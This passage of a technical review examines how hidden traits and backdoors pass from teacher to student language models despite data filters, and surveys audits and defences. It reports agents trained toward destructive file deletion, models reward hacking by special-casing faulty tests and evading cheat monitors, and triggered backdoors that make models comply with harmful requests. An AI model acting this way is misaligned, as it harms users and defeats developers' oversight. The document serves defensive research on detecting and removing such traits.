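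Passing a security analyser is also weak evidence that code is secure if the model saw the analyser's warnings while writing it. Lunghi and colleagues tested methods that show a model these warnings so that it can fix its code. On tasks chosen because they tend to trigger warnings, the methods significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons. A separate security judge confirmed a significant improvement in only two. A teacher that revises its code until the analyser finds nothing may therefore produce data that passes the filter without being much safer.

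### Three correct versions of one function

Those failures concern flaws that a better tool or a careful reviewer could find. A statistical trace is different, because no single example contains a flaw. Here are three ways to count the orders above a limit:

```python
def count_large(orders, limit):
    # Count the orders above the limit
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        if order > limit:
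            total += 1
    return total
```

```python
def count_large(amounts, threshold):
    return sum(1 for amount in amounts if amount > threshold)
```

```python
def count_large(values, cutoff):
    """Return how many values exceed the cutoff."""
    return len([v for v in values if v > cutoff])
```

All three differ only in their names, comments and whether they use a loop. They give the same answer for any list of numbers, so they pass the same tests. None contains a suspicious string or an unsafe pattern. A judge might rate one higher for its style, but nothing in the others justifies rejecting them.

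Suppose that a clean teacher writes the loop 50% of the time and a compromised one 53%. Seeing one loop multiplies the odds that the teacher is compromised by 0.53/0.50 = 1.06, which is almost no evidence. But the evidence adds up. Over 10,000 examples from the compromised teacher, the expected logarithm of the odds is

$$10{,}000\times\Big[0.53\ln\tfrac{0.53}{0.50}+0.47\ln\tfrac{0.47}{0.50}\Big]\approx 18,$$

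or about 65 million to one, if the two possibilities were equally likely at the start. A filter that passes or fails each example separately never does this sum.

The calculation favors the developer because it assumes they know both rates in advance. Real traces are probably also harder to find than a surplus of loops, since the order of the teacher's choices can matter as well as their frequency. Nobody has shown that a preference for loops can carry a trait, but Blank and colleagues passed a liking for cats through filtered code, which suggests that choices about this small are enough.

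### Accurate paraphrases from a biased teacher

Paraphrasing is a stricter test of content filters because the experimenters fix the meaning of every example. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano in a system prompt that it loved dolphins, then had it rewrite 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. They instructed it to keep the exact meaning and leave out its own views.

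A judge scored each rewrite from 0 to 1 for accuracy, and the experimenters discarded any that scored 0.95 or lower. They also removed rewrites containing words associated with the animal, which for dolphins included "ocean", "swim" and "sonar". They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining rewrites and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. They trained a control student on rewrites, filtered in the same way, that the same model had produced without the animal prompt.

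In a second experiment, the sentences attacked the animal the teacher loved, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how many percentage points more often students named the animal than control students did.

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
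| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

Fine-tuning on paraphrases cannot explain the difference, since both groups of students were trained that way. Reading about dolphins thousands of times cannot explain it either, because control students trained on the insults named dolphins 34.4% of the time, which is not significantly different from the untouched model's 31.8%.

That control also makes the second experiment a little less striking. The insults did not reduce the control students' preference for dolphins, so they may have done little to counteract the teacher's preference. Gisler and colleagues point out that a task requiring the student to express an opinion might give a different result.

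The main doubt is whether the rewrites were as neutral as the judge rated them. The teacher was prompted to imbue its answers with love for the animal, which conflicts with the instruction to paraphrase faithfully. The second judge's rejects included seven dolphin insults that the teacher had softened or reversed, equal to about 0.3% of the accepted rewrites. The teacher changed one sentence about taking money away from dolphin conservation into one about redirecting funds towards dolphins. At that rate, the training set would contain about 30 such examples. They are unlikely to explain the result, because the effect was just as large with sentences unrelated to animals.

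Gisler and colleagues also compared word counts and found that "wave" appeared five times in the dolphin teacher's rewrites and once in the control's, but always in a fitting context, such as a sound wave. They acknowledge that subtle differences in meaning could remain, and no person checked the rewrites systematically. The experiment used one model for both teacher and student and tested only animal preferences. Its error bars reflect variation between questions, not between training runs, so the small effects for elephants and wolves may not be reliable.

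### Whether related references slipped through

Merve Hickok, president and policy director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suspected that Cloud and colleagues had not removed every meaningful reference to the teacher's traits in their original study (Scientific American, *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*). They had filtered out numbers with well-known bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but a list like that could easily be incomplete.

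Alex Cloud replied that the student and teacher models do no better than chance at identifying which numbers go with a trait. His paper acknowledges that references to the trait could have slipped through the filter, but reports an effect without them.

The reply is reasonable but not decisive, since a model might fail to recognise a reference that still affects it in training. Later experiments provide stronger evidence against the objection. Any model should be able to learn a meaningful link between cats and the number nine, yet students from other model families learned almost nothing from numbers generated by a teacher that preferred cats. Shuffling the lists also removed the effect, even though every number was kept. Leftover references are therefore probably a minor factor in number sequences.

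Hickok's suspicion has much stronger support for ordinary text, where a newer judge roughly halved the preference for Catholicism that Feng and colleagues measured. Draganov and colleagues found that sentiment in instruction data crossed model families and survived all 11 dataset-level defences they tested. The paraphrase experiment falls in between, and training a student from another model family on the dolphin teacher's rewrites would help settle it.

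### Filtered plans from a destructive agent

Animal preferences are easy to measure but harmless. Dang and colleagues tested a habit of deleting things, which would matter in a coding agent. They created a teacher by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right answer. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and generating reports, and the keyword filter described above removed anything that hinted at destruction. They trained a student with the same base model on what remained.

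The experimenters gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a reversible action such as archiving. In one version the student wrote a single plan, and in the other it could make up to eight tool calls and see the result of each, which let it investigate before acting.

| Model | Destructive action first, single plan | Destructive action first, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
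|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to take reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The single-plan results exaggerate the transfer because all three teachers wrote short plans that committed to an action immediately, and students that copied this habit sometimes chose a destructive action. When the students could look around before acting, the harmless teachers' students acted almost like the untouched model, but the destructive teacher's student did not. The strength of the effect is uncertain because three training runs gave single-plan rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

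Adding a judge made no difference. The experimenters told it to reject any plan that even hinted at disposing of something, and it removed one of 1,200 plans. The average rate for new students was 41.8%, higher than before but well within the variation between runs. The judge had correctly sorted eight test plans beforehand, a small trial but enough to show that it could do the task.

Dang and colleagues suggest that the filter itself may have created a signal. It removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but at most three of 400 from either harmless teacher. It removed every plan for some of the 60 safe prompts, and in one run it left only 22 prompts. The student therefore trained on an unusual selection of tasks, and a reviewer who approved every remaining plan would not notice the missing ones.

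Heavy selection by the filter might help the destructive habit pass to students, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Students tended to be more destructive when the filter had kept less data, though the pattern was not statistically significant. Heavy selection is not necessary, because the habit also passed from teachers of 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the data.

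Simple imitation does not explain the result either. The filtered plans contained milder actions than those taken by the teacher trained to take reversible actions, so a student that copied the filtered plans should have become more cautious. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the habit.

The researchers also tried editing the data instead of deleting it. In transcripts of shell tasks, they replaced every command that gave all users full access to a file with a more restrictive one. The student later chose full access first in 2 of 26 tasks on TerminalBench, a benchmark of real command-line work, while the untouched model never did. Two cases are too few to tell whether the edit failed.

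### Training data with the cheating removed

The filtering result most relevant to coding models comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Misalignment remained after they filtered out the episodes of cheating. The summary by Askin and colleagues gives no rates, so it does not show whether the filter helped a little or not at all.

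In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the main experiment with open models. Most models learned to cheat, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. Four models that had learned about the cheats from synthetic documents gave misaligned responses 5.7–12.8% of the time across all the tests. Much of that came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the rate reached 65%. If cheating leads to misalignment only in some training setups, the effect of filtering probably varies between setups too.

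A smaller experiment, described in the 2025 blog post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tests the filter more directly. It used coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a model could pass them all only by writing a special case for the faulty one. GPT-4o-mini cheated 28% of the time when a system prompt urged it to pass the tests by any means. The experimenters sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and discarded any remaining cheats. They then trained a fresh GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers, without the prompt that had encouraged cheating.

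The student cheated significantly more often than the original model on new problems of the same kind. When the experimenters left the encouraging prompt in the training data, cheating fell, as you would expect from training on honest examples.

A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* suggested that the judge might have missed some cheats. One of the experimenters replied that the dataset had only 146 examples, and that she had checked many by hand and removed two or three that the judge had missed. The effect had also appeared in a multiple-choice version, which didn't need a judge.

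The most likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the code. In half of the honest answers, the reasoning mentioned the tests, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. The filter judged the final code, so this reasoning about the tests stayed in the training data. Training on these answers also made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less afterwards, but still more than when the training data included the prompt. Because the effect also appeared in models that had not written the data, at least part of it came from content that a person could read. A developer could try removing the reasoning or filtering it along with the code, but the experimenters did not test either approach.

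When filtering is used during reinforcement learning, the model can also learn to cheat in ways the filter misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) compared ways of using a monitor that recognises only some cheats. Discarding or penalising flagged attempts kept detectable cheating low but left high rates of undetectable cheating. Another method concentrated the cheating in a separate set of added weights and then deleted them. Cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero, and the models still solved about 16 percentage points more tasks than before training.

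### Filtering by effect instead of content

If a trait leaves nothing to read, a developer might instead remove the examples that do most to produce it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this on number sequences from animal-loving teachers. They scored each training example $z$ by its estimated influence on an answer $q$ that names the animal:

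$$\mathrm{IF}(z,q) = \nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(q).$$

The two gradients show which weight changes would make $z$ and $q$ more likely, and $H^{-1}$ adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A high score means that learning the numbers also makes the model more likely to name the animal. The exact calculation takes too much compute for a language model, so the researchers compared approximations.

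The best approximation worked well in some cases. When a Qwen2.5-3B student trained on numbers from a dog-loving teacher, the highest-scoring 30% of sequences alone produced the full effect. Students trained only on low-scoring sequences named dogs less often than the untouched model. The separation was much weaker for elephants. In OLMo-3-7B, ranking whole sequences did almost nothing for any animal except dogs.

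Leaving individual tokens out of the loss generally worked better than dropping whole sequences, which makes sense if a few scattered tokens carry the trait. Divergence tokens were usually the best guide to which tokens mattered, but finding them requires comparison teachers with other traits. To use the influence score, a developer has to know which behaviour to look for. Neither method would be likely to remove a trait that nobody suspects.

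### Where filters do work

Filters are most useful when the harm is in the examples they remove, as with the unsafe query in the customer function. Even a filter that catches only some insecure code may help, because the share of insecure code in the training data affects how much misalignment a student develops.

The warnings can be more useful for repairing code than for discarding it. Lunghi and colleagues stopped a model as soon as its code triggered a warning, removed the flagged line and everything after it, and added the warning to the prompt. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, on tasks that tend to trigger warnings, this raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. It helped most with flaws that had a local fix, such as replacing an unsafe XML parser. It caused errors when the rule conflicted with the task. Semgrep flags a network setting that one benchmark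 requires, and models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases despite a prompt to put the task first. A filter using that rule would discard correct programs because they contain the required setting.

Filtering can also stop cheating from spreading when the traces are explicit. Khalifa and colleagues found that their student models stopped learning to cheat once the cheating examples were removed, and they recommend filtering the data before training wherever possible. Their filter had an advantage over the one in the blog post because it could compare each answer with the original puzzle and because the teacher had not been prompted to cheat.

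Triggered responses are also a good target for filters, provided the student trains only on text. If the developer removes every response that shows the backdoor's target behaviour, the student has no examples that pair the trigger with that behaviour. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to take destructive actions only after a trigger phrase, and students trained on its filtered plans inherited none of this behaviour. But the teacher's backdoor was weak, producing destructive actions in 18–64% of triggered tasks, so a stronger one might have passed to the students despite the filtering.

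The same filter helps much less in on-policy distillation. The teacher's scores still passed on misalignment after Askin and colleagues removed the student's bad answers. Removing the target response also does not remove the triggered prompts. In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026), more than 85% of the triggered examples remained after the experimenters deleted every refusal and thinned out the rest.

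## How to check a teacher, its data and its students

Content filters examine one example at a time, which is why they missed the preferences that Gisler and colleagues passed on through accurate paraphrases. A developer can also check the teacher, the dataset as a whole, and the trained student. Most of these checks need access to a model's weights, and several work only if the developer already suspects a particular trait.

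### Recording and testing the teacher

The easiest precaution is to record which model wrote each example. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) argues that reliance on model-written datasets creates a hidden attack surface and raises concerns about the origins of the models that write them. A useful record would include the exact version of the teacher's weights, its base model, its system prompt and the source of the task prompts. The system prompt matters because many of the cat-loving teachers in the number experiments differed from a clean model only in their prompt.

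A record of which teacher generated each example lets a developer check whether the teacher and student share a base model, and remove every example from a teacher that later turns out to be compromised. The record doesn't detect hidden traits or backdoors by itself, and both uses fail if the dataset's publisher made a mistake or lied in the record.

The next step is to test the teacher itself, which is difficult if it behaves normally on every subject but one. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to favour either owls or the soft drink Fanta. They chose a point in training where the model showed the preference when asked about the subject but hardly ever mentioned it otherwise. Two automated auditing agents, Petri and AuditBench Investigator, then questioned the model in 30 separate sessions each. Both agents try many lines of questioning,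 and neither was told the subject.

Talaei and colleagues made the preference easier to find by deliberately making an imperfect copy of the suspect model. They froze the weights of its base model and added a cartridge, a small block of trainable values that the model processes as if they came before every prompt. They then trained the cartridge $\alpha$ so that the base model's probabilities $p_\alpha$ matched the suspect's probabilities $p_B$ on 5,000 everyday instructions:

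$$L_{\text{detect}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_B(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\alpha(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The cartridge is too small to copy everything that fine-tuning changed, so it learns mainly the most consistent change. Talaei and colleagues argue that the other changes partly mask the preference on unrelated prompts. For example, if the preference raises the score of "Fanta" by 0.50 and the rest of the fine-tuning lowers it by 0.45, the suspect model's score is only 0.05 above the base model's. A cartridge that learns the first change but not the second raises the score by 0.50, and the copy starts to mention Fanta openly.

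The table gives the share of sessions in which the auditor identified the preference.

| Model tested | Owls, Petri | Owls, AuditBench | Fanta, Petri | Fanta, AuditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 37% | 13% | 33% | 17% |
| Copy made with a cartridge | 70% | 30% | 100% | 67% |
| Copy made with LoRA | 10% | 6% | 47% | 20% |
| Copy made with full fine-tuning | 17% | 11% | 47% | 40% |

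The auditors usually missed the preference for Fanta in the two larger kinds of copy, even though these copies named it in 70–74% of relevant answers. Capacity probably doesn't fully explain this, because LoRA copies never scored above 47% with Petri at any rank from 1 to 256. The suspect model had learned its preference from a prompted teacher, and a cartridge works much like a prompt, so a trait from fine-tuning on flawed code might be harder to expose this way. However, the method also worked on a second model family and after the suspect was trained further.

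The test requires the base model's weights and the suspect's full output probabilities, which rules out many commercial teachers. The auditors also had special instructions to look for preferences, because Petri normally tests for harmful behaviour such as deception. A developer therefore has to guess what kind of trait to look for, though not its subject. A backdoor with a rare trigger would probably be harder to find, because it barely changes the answers to everyday instructions and so gives the cartridge little to learn. A developer can also run the test on a finished student, using the student's own starting weights as the base.

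### A teacher from another base

Using a teacher whose base model is unrelated to the student's protects well against purely subliminal transfer, but not against flaws or triggered answers written in the data. This protection is also limited when a model chooses the training examples instead of writing them.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used a selection method that Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) had developed. The data consisted of prompts $x$, each with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. A small OLMo model scored every pair with and without a system prompt $s$ that told it to be extremely sycophantic:

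$$w = \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x, s)}{p(y^- \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}.$$

A high score means the sycophantic prompt made the model favour the preferred response more strongly. Hu and colleagues kept the 25,000 highest-scoring of 740,000 pairs, after adjusting for length, and trained five models to favour the preferred responses. All five became more sycophantic, including four unrelated to OLMo. The same procedure with a prompt describing an evil AI made all five more misaligned.

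According to Aden-Ali and colleagues, the selected pairs look unrelated to the prompt used to select them. This matters for code because many pipelines use a judge model to choose between working solutions. The experiments used general preference data, so they do not show that a compromised judge could pass on a trait through code. But they are a good reason to record which model graded the data as well as which one wrote it.

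### Comparing gradients with a suspected trait

Once the data exists, a developer can examine what it would do to a model before training on it. Hadley and Gultepe tried this with number sequences from teachers that they had steered toward particular animals. They asked the untouched model to talk about each of 55 animals and recorded its activations $h$ at the start of the answer. The vector for animal $a$ is the difference from the average:

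$$v_a = h(a) - \frac{1}{55}\sum_{a'} h(a').$$

They then passed each dataset through the untouched model and averaged the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. This average indicates how the activations would have to change for the model to predict the data better. If the teacher had a steering vector for cats, the average should line up more closely with $v_{\text{cat}}$ than with the vectors for other animals.

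The average gradients showed signs of the animal clearly in Gemma 2B and weakly in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations showed none in either model, even when Hadley and Gultepe compared 512 examples from a steered teacher with 512 from a normal one. Using the average gradients as steering vectors shifted Gemma's preferences moderately and Llama's hardly at all. Hadley and Gultepe reported the pattern of similarities, but not how often an auditor would pick out the right animal.

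The method failed completely for prompted teachers in both models. It also depends on having the right vector to compare against. Without one, the gradients were too weak to interpret, and Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they probably couldn't have identified the animals without knowing the candidates. A developer could prepare vectors for a few known dangers, such as malice or a habit of deleting files. A match would be a reason for closer testing rather than proof, and the developer could conclude very little from a poor match.

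### Putting a hidden effect into words

Hu and colleagues developed a method, SALVE, that does not need a list of suspects. It looks for a system prompt that would make the untouched model likely to write the dataset. If the teacher wrote the data under a prompt $s^*$, the expected loss under any other prompt $s$ is

$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\big].$$

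The first term measures the randomness of the teacher's own answers and does not depend on $s$. The second is never negative and is zero when $s = s^*$, so no prompt fits better than the teacher's own. An auditor with unlimited, unfiltered data and a perfect search would recover that prompt.

Searching all possible texts is impractical, so SALVE starts with a soft prompt, a set of 128 trainable vectors that take the place of words. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors to fit the data while the model's weights stay fixed. Hu and colleagues then ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which leads it to put the vectors into ordinary language. They build the text one sentence at a time over 12 rounds. In each round, they sample 64 possible next sentences, measure how well each partial prompt predicts 256 training examples, and keep the best four.

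Hu and colleagues tested this prompt search on number sequences from Qwen teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. The recovered prompt named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. One prompt for the cat data described an enthusiastic assistant with "a profound love for cats". When a fresh model was given the recovered prompts, it named the animal in 88% of its answers. The average loss was 0.523 with no system prompt, 0.410 with the teacher's real prompt and 0.437 with the recovered ones, so the recovered prompts achieved about three-quarters of the real prompt's reduction in loss.

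Seven standard prompt-optimisation methods never produced a prompt naming the animal in 20 runs each. In one of them, GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the data and proposed prompts, but these were only generic instructions about number puzzles. Several others lowered the loss with strings of gibberish. An earlier method that also turned soft prompts into words succeeded in seven runs. Sampling complete prompts and keeping the best worked as well as the sentence-by-sentence search, with 18 successes, though the full search helped in harder cases.

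The prompts SALVE recovered also revealed teachers' animal preferences that Llama 3 students had barely acquired under the usual training recipe. Hu and colleagues then added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt, and in another test trained only the table that converts tokens into vectors. Each change caused Llama students to acquire the preferences. A trial student that looks normal is weak evidence that its data is clean, since a different recipe might bring the trait out.

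Real datasets usually combine several sources. Hu and colleagues replaced part of the data for cats and for each of the other animals with random numbers or numbers from an unbiased model. The animal began to appear in the recovered prompts at about the same mixture at which the student's preference for it began to rise. This is reassuring for broad traits, but a backdoor might need only a couple of hundred triggered examples, and a single prompt describing the whole dataset could easily omit them.

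The method was much less reliable for steered teachers. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but selected a more generic one that fitted the data better. This problem might be worse with code, because a prompt asking for concise Python would improve the predictions far more than one describing a hidden trait. An auditor could read all the candidate prompts instead of only the best-fitting one, but would get more false leads.

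For the preference data chosen for sycophancy or misalignment, a second language model read each recovered prompt and guessed how training would change behaviour. For almost every student, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that led to the right guess. Prompts from randomly chosen data almost never did, so false alarms were rare. Some prompts were of little use, such as one from the sycophancy data that only recommended a movie. Useful prompts could also contain irrelevant text. One with a promise to give only compliments led to the right guess every time, but it also included a remark about carbohydrates.

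An auditor can use SALVE without knowing what trait to look for, but needs the weights of a suitable model. The evidence for SALVE comes from datasets that Hu and colleagues built to contain a hidden effect, mostly lists of numbers, so SALVE's accuracy on an ordinary code dataset is unknown.

### Looking for what several datasets share

Egan and colleagues point out that earlier ways of preventing subliminal learning, such as leaving divergence tokens out of the loss, require knowing the trait. Their method, STIFLE, compares small trial students trained on different kinds of data from the same teacher. The students' skills should vary with the data, while a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should appear in every student.

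Let $\Delta_j$ be the weight change from training on dataset $j$, $\bar\Delta$ the average over all $m$ datasets, and $S$ the matrix that records how the changes vary around that average. The estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^\top.$$

In effect, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose three datasets move a student by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait direction and by 3, 9 and 3 along the direction of some skill. The average movement is five times larger for the skill, but the variance is about 0.0067 for the trait and 8 for the skill, so the estimate gives the trait a weight of 150 and the skill a weight of 0.625.

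Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten kinds of data for each animal, including code, mathematics and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine trial students and removed it from the tenth. In the cases they show, removing it at some strength eliminated the preference without harming task performance. When they moved the student much further along the same line, it began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. A developer could use this to identify the trait before removing it, but moving the model too far makes it write nonsense.

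Egan and colleagues had no suitable measure of performance on their code task, so it is still unknown whether removal harms coding ability. They also used the same system prompt to create the trait in every dataset and left backdoors to future work. STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher is clean. If all the datasets were code, that direction might well be a shared coding skill or style. A developer would do better to also have the teacher write unrelated text, such as name lists and summaries, just for the audit.

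### Damping unusual teacher probabilities

During on-policy distillation, the teacher's probabilities can pass a backdoor to the student even when the student's answers are harmless. Fu and colleagues designed a defence, Difference Gated Distillation, that checks whether one unusual word in the prompt has a suspicious effect on those probabilities.

The first step is to find rare words in the prompt that could be triggers. A language model helps to replace them with synonyms, and a further check confirms that the task still means the same thing. The student answers the original prompt, and the teacher scores that answer twice, once with each version of the prompt. At each position $k$ this gives two distributions, $q_k$ for the original and $q_k^R$ for the rewritten prompt. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are:

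$$s_k = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_k \,\|\, M_k) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_k^R \,\|\, M_k), \qquad M_k = \tfrac12(q_k + q_k^R).$$

If $s_k$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the student learns from $q_k^R$ at that position instead of $q_k$. Fu and colleagues recommend $\tau = 0.0025$, which is very strict. If the teacher is choosing between two tokens, a shift in one token's probability from 50% to 58% is enough to exceed it.

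The defence was tested on a Llama-3.2-3B teacher and student at 2% trigger exposure, with compliance with harmful requests as the target. The comparison includes ONION, which deletes words that make a prompt less fluent, and three methods that alter or retrain the weights.

| Defence | With trigger | Without trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 points |
| Difference Gated Distillation | 15.0% | 5.0% | 10.0 points |
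| ONION | 30.8% | 21.7% | 9.2 points |
| Fine-mixing | 40.8% | 23.3% | 17.5 points |
| Fine-pruning | 50.8% | 25.0% | 25.8 points |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 55.0% | 31.7% | 23.3 points |

ONION narrowed the difference between the triggered and untriggered compliance rates as much as the new defence did, but partly because its student complied more often without the trigger. The new defence lowered both rates, so its student was safer.

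The threshold also affects ordinary performance. The last three columns give scores on IFEval (precise instruction-following), MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Threshold $\tau$ | With trigger | Without trigger | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 4.2% | 55.7% | 53.2% | 24.3% |
| 0.0025 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 71.3% | 59.8% | 35.2% |
| 0.005 | 24.2% | 8.3% | 73.1% | 61.7% | 33.1% |
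| 0.01 | 31.7% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| 0.02 | 40.0% | 9.2% | 78.1% | 64.3% | 35.4% |

The recommended setting lowers the student's scores by about 7 points on IFEval and 4 on MMLU compared with the loosest setting. The GSM8K scores varied too much between runs to show a trend. Fu and colleagues give no scores for an undefended student, so the full drop could be larger.

The defence requires the teacher's probabilities and enough compute to score every answer twice. It also assumes that the trigger is a rare word, so it would probably miss the triggers that De Muri and colleagues built from common words. It does nothing about a teacher that is misaligned on every prompt, since changing a word would barely alter that teacher's probabilities. The defence is also harder to apply to source code, where many names of functions and variables are rare words and replacing one can change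 what the program does.

### Testing teacher and student together

Sumit and colleagues recommend testing both the teacher and the student after training, using the same inputs with the trigger, with control strings and with neither. They also recommend trying the trigger in several positions and training another student on the same prompts without the teacher. Each step is needed because, in their experiments, some students reacted to any odd string, others reacted to the trigger only at the end of a prompt, and some learned the backdoor just as well without a teacher.

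The study's version of the audit used 120 instructions, each in eight forms: one with the trigger, one unchanged and six with different control strings. Each model answered every form eight times, for a total of 7,680 answers per model. The models were small, and all the study's experiments together took about 300 GPU hours.

The choice of control sentences can change how precise a backdoor appears. In one test, the trigger was a sentence about the regulatory climate added to the end of the prompt. Three control sentences described other outside circumstances, such as the weather, and three asked for a certain kind of reply, such as a concise one. The Qwen teachers had a selectivity of 0.93 against the reply requests, which suggests a precise backdoor. Their selectivity was only 0.17 against the sentences about circumstances, because those set off the refusal almost as often as the trigger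 did. The students scored 0.69 and 0.11, respectively. An auditor who used only the reply requests as controls would have missed how often these models might refuse ordinary requests.

The main weakness of this audit is that the auditor must know the trigger or have a short list of candidates. Otherwise, the audit can still show that a student has become more likely than its teacher to refuse or misbehave in general, but it would miss a well-hidden backdoor. The audit also tested refusals rather than code. For a coding model, the developer would look for a security flaw instead of a refusal, and would use a judge or security tests to recognise it, since a search for one exact response can miss a backdoor.

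Security tests are worth running even if nobody suspects a trigger. They should cover code the student writes under the system prompt its users will have. Static analysers miss many flaws, so the checks should also include tests of both security and function. The most informative comparison is with a student trained on the same tasks but with solutions from a trusted source.

Small differences take a lot of testing to find. In the study by Firouzi and Ghafari, 39% of GPT-4o's programs contained the weakness that the task tended to produce. If a compromised teacher raised a student's rate from 39% to 42%, a developer would need roughly 4,200 programs from each student for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A rare but consistent flaw is easier to find if the test can detect it. If a flaw appears in 1% of programs, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including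 at least one program with the flaw.

### Repairing a student with an aligned teacher

A developer who finds a misaligned student may be able to repair it by distillation. Askin and colleagues took students they had misaligned with harmful advice and similar data, then trained them with the untouched original model as the teacher. They used the 240 ordinary requests from their earlier experiments as prompts and did not filter the answers. Sequence, logit and on-policy distillation all reduced misalignment to near the original model's level.

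Logit distillation from an aligned teacher reduced a misaligned student's average rate of misaligned answers from 75.3% to 0.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 70.1% to 0.6% in Qwen3-14B. The effect was weaker in the other direction, where a misaligned teacher passed on only part of its misalignment to an aligned student. Askin and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had received extensive safety training before they were misaligned. If so, the aligned teacher was mostly restoring behaviour the student had already learned.

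Another experiment replaced the ordinary text with 800 of the harmful examples that had misaligned the student. The aligned teacher only supplied its probabilities for that text, yet misalignment in Llama fell to 3.3%. The reported figure for Qwen is 0.4%, but all four results behind it are identical to those for Llama on ordinary text, which may be a copying error. The Llama result still shows that an aligned teacher's probabilities can outweigh harmful text. It doesn't justify reusing such data in sequence distillation, where the student would learn to imitate it.

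Askin and colleagues measured misalignment but did not test whether the students kept their other skills. Training a coding model to match its original version could also undo some of what it had learned about code, so a developer would need to repeat the coding tests afterwards.

The students in these experiments had no triggered backdoors, so the results do not show that the repair works on them. It may not, because a student with a well-hidden backdoor already answers ordinary prompts much as an aligned teacher would. The loss on those prompts is therefore small, and training on them would probably do little to change the student's response to the trigger. Including triggered prompts would expose the difference, but the developer would have to know the trigger.

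Evidence from related methods is mixed. Sumit and colleagues note that other researchers have proposed distillation as a way to remove backdoors from neural networks, and that Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors in language models can persist through safety training. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, a student fine-tuned on clean data still complied with 55% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. This is only indirect evidence about the repair, because that method did not use an aligned teacher's probabilities. Until someone tests the repair on a backdoored student, with and without the trigger, a low rate of misaligned answers afterwards is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.
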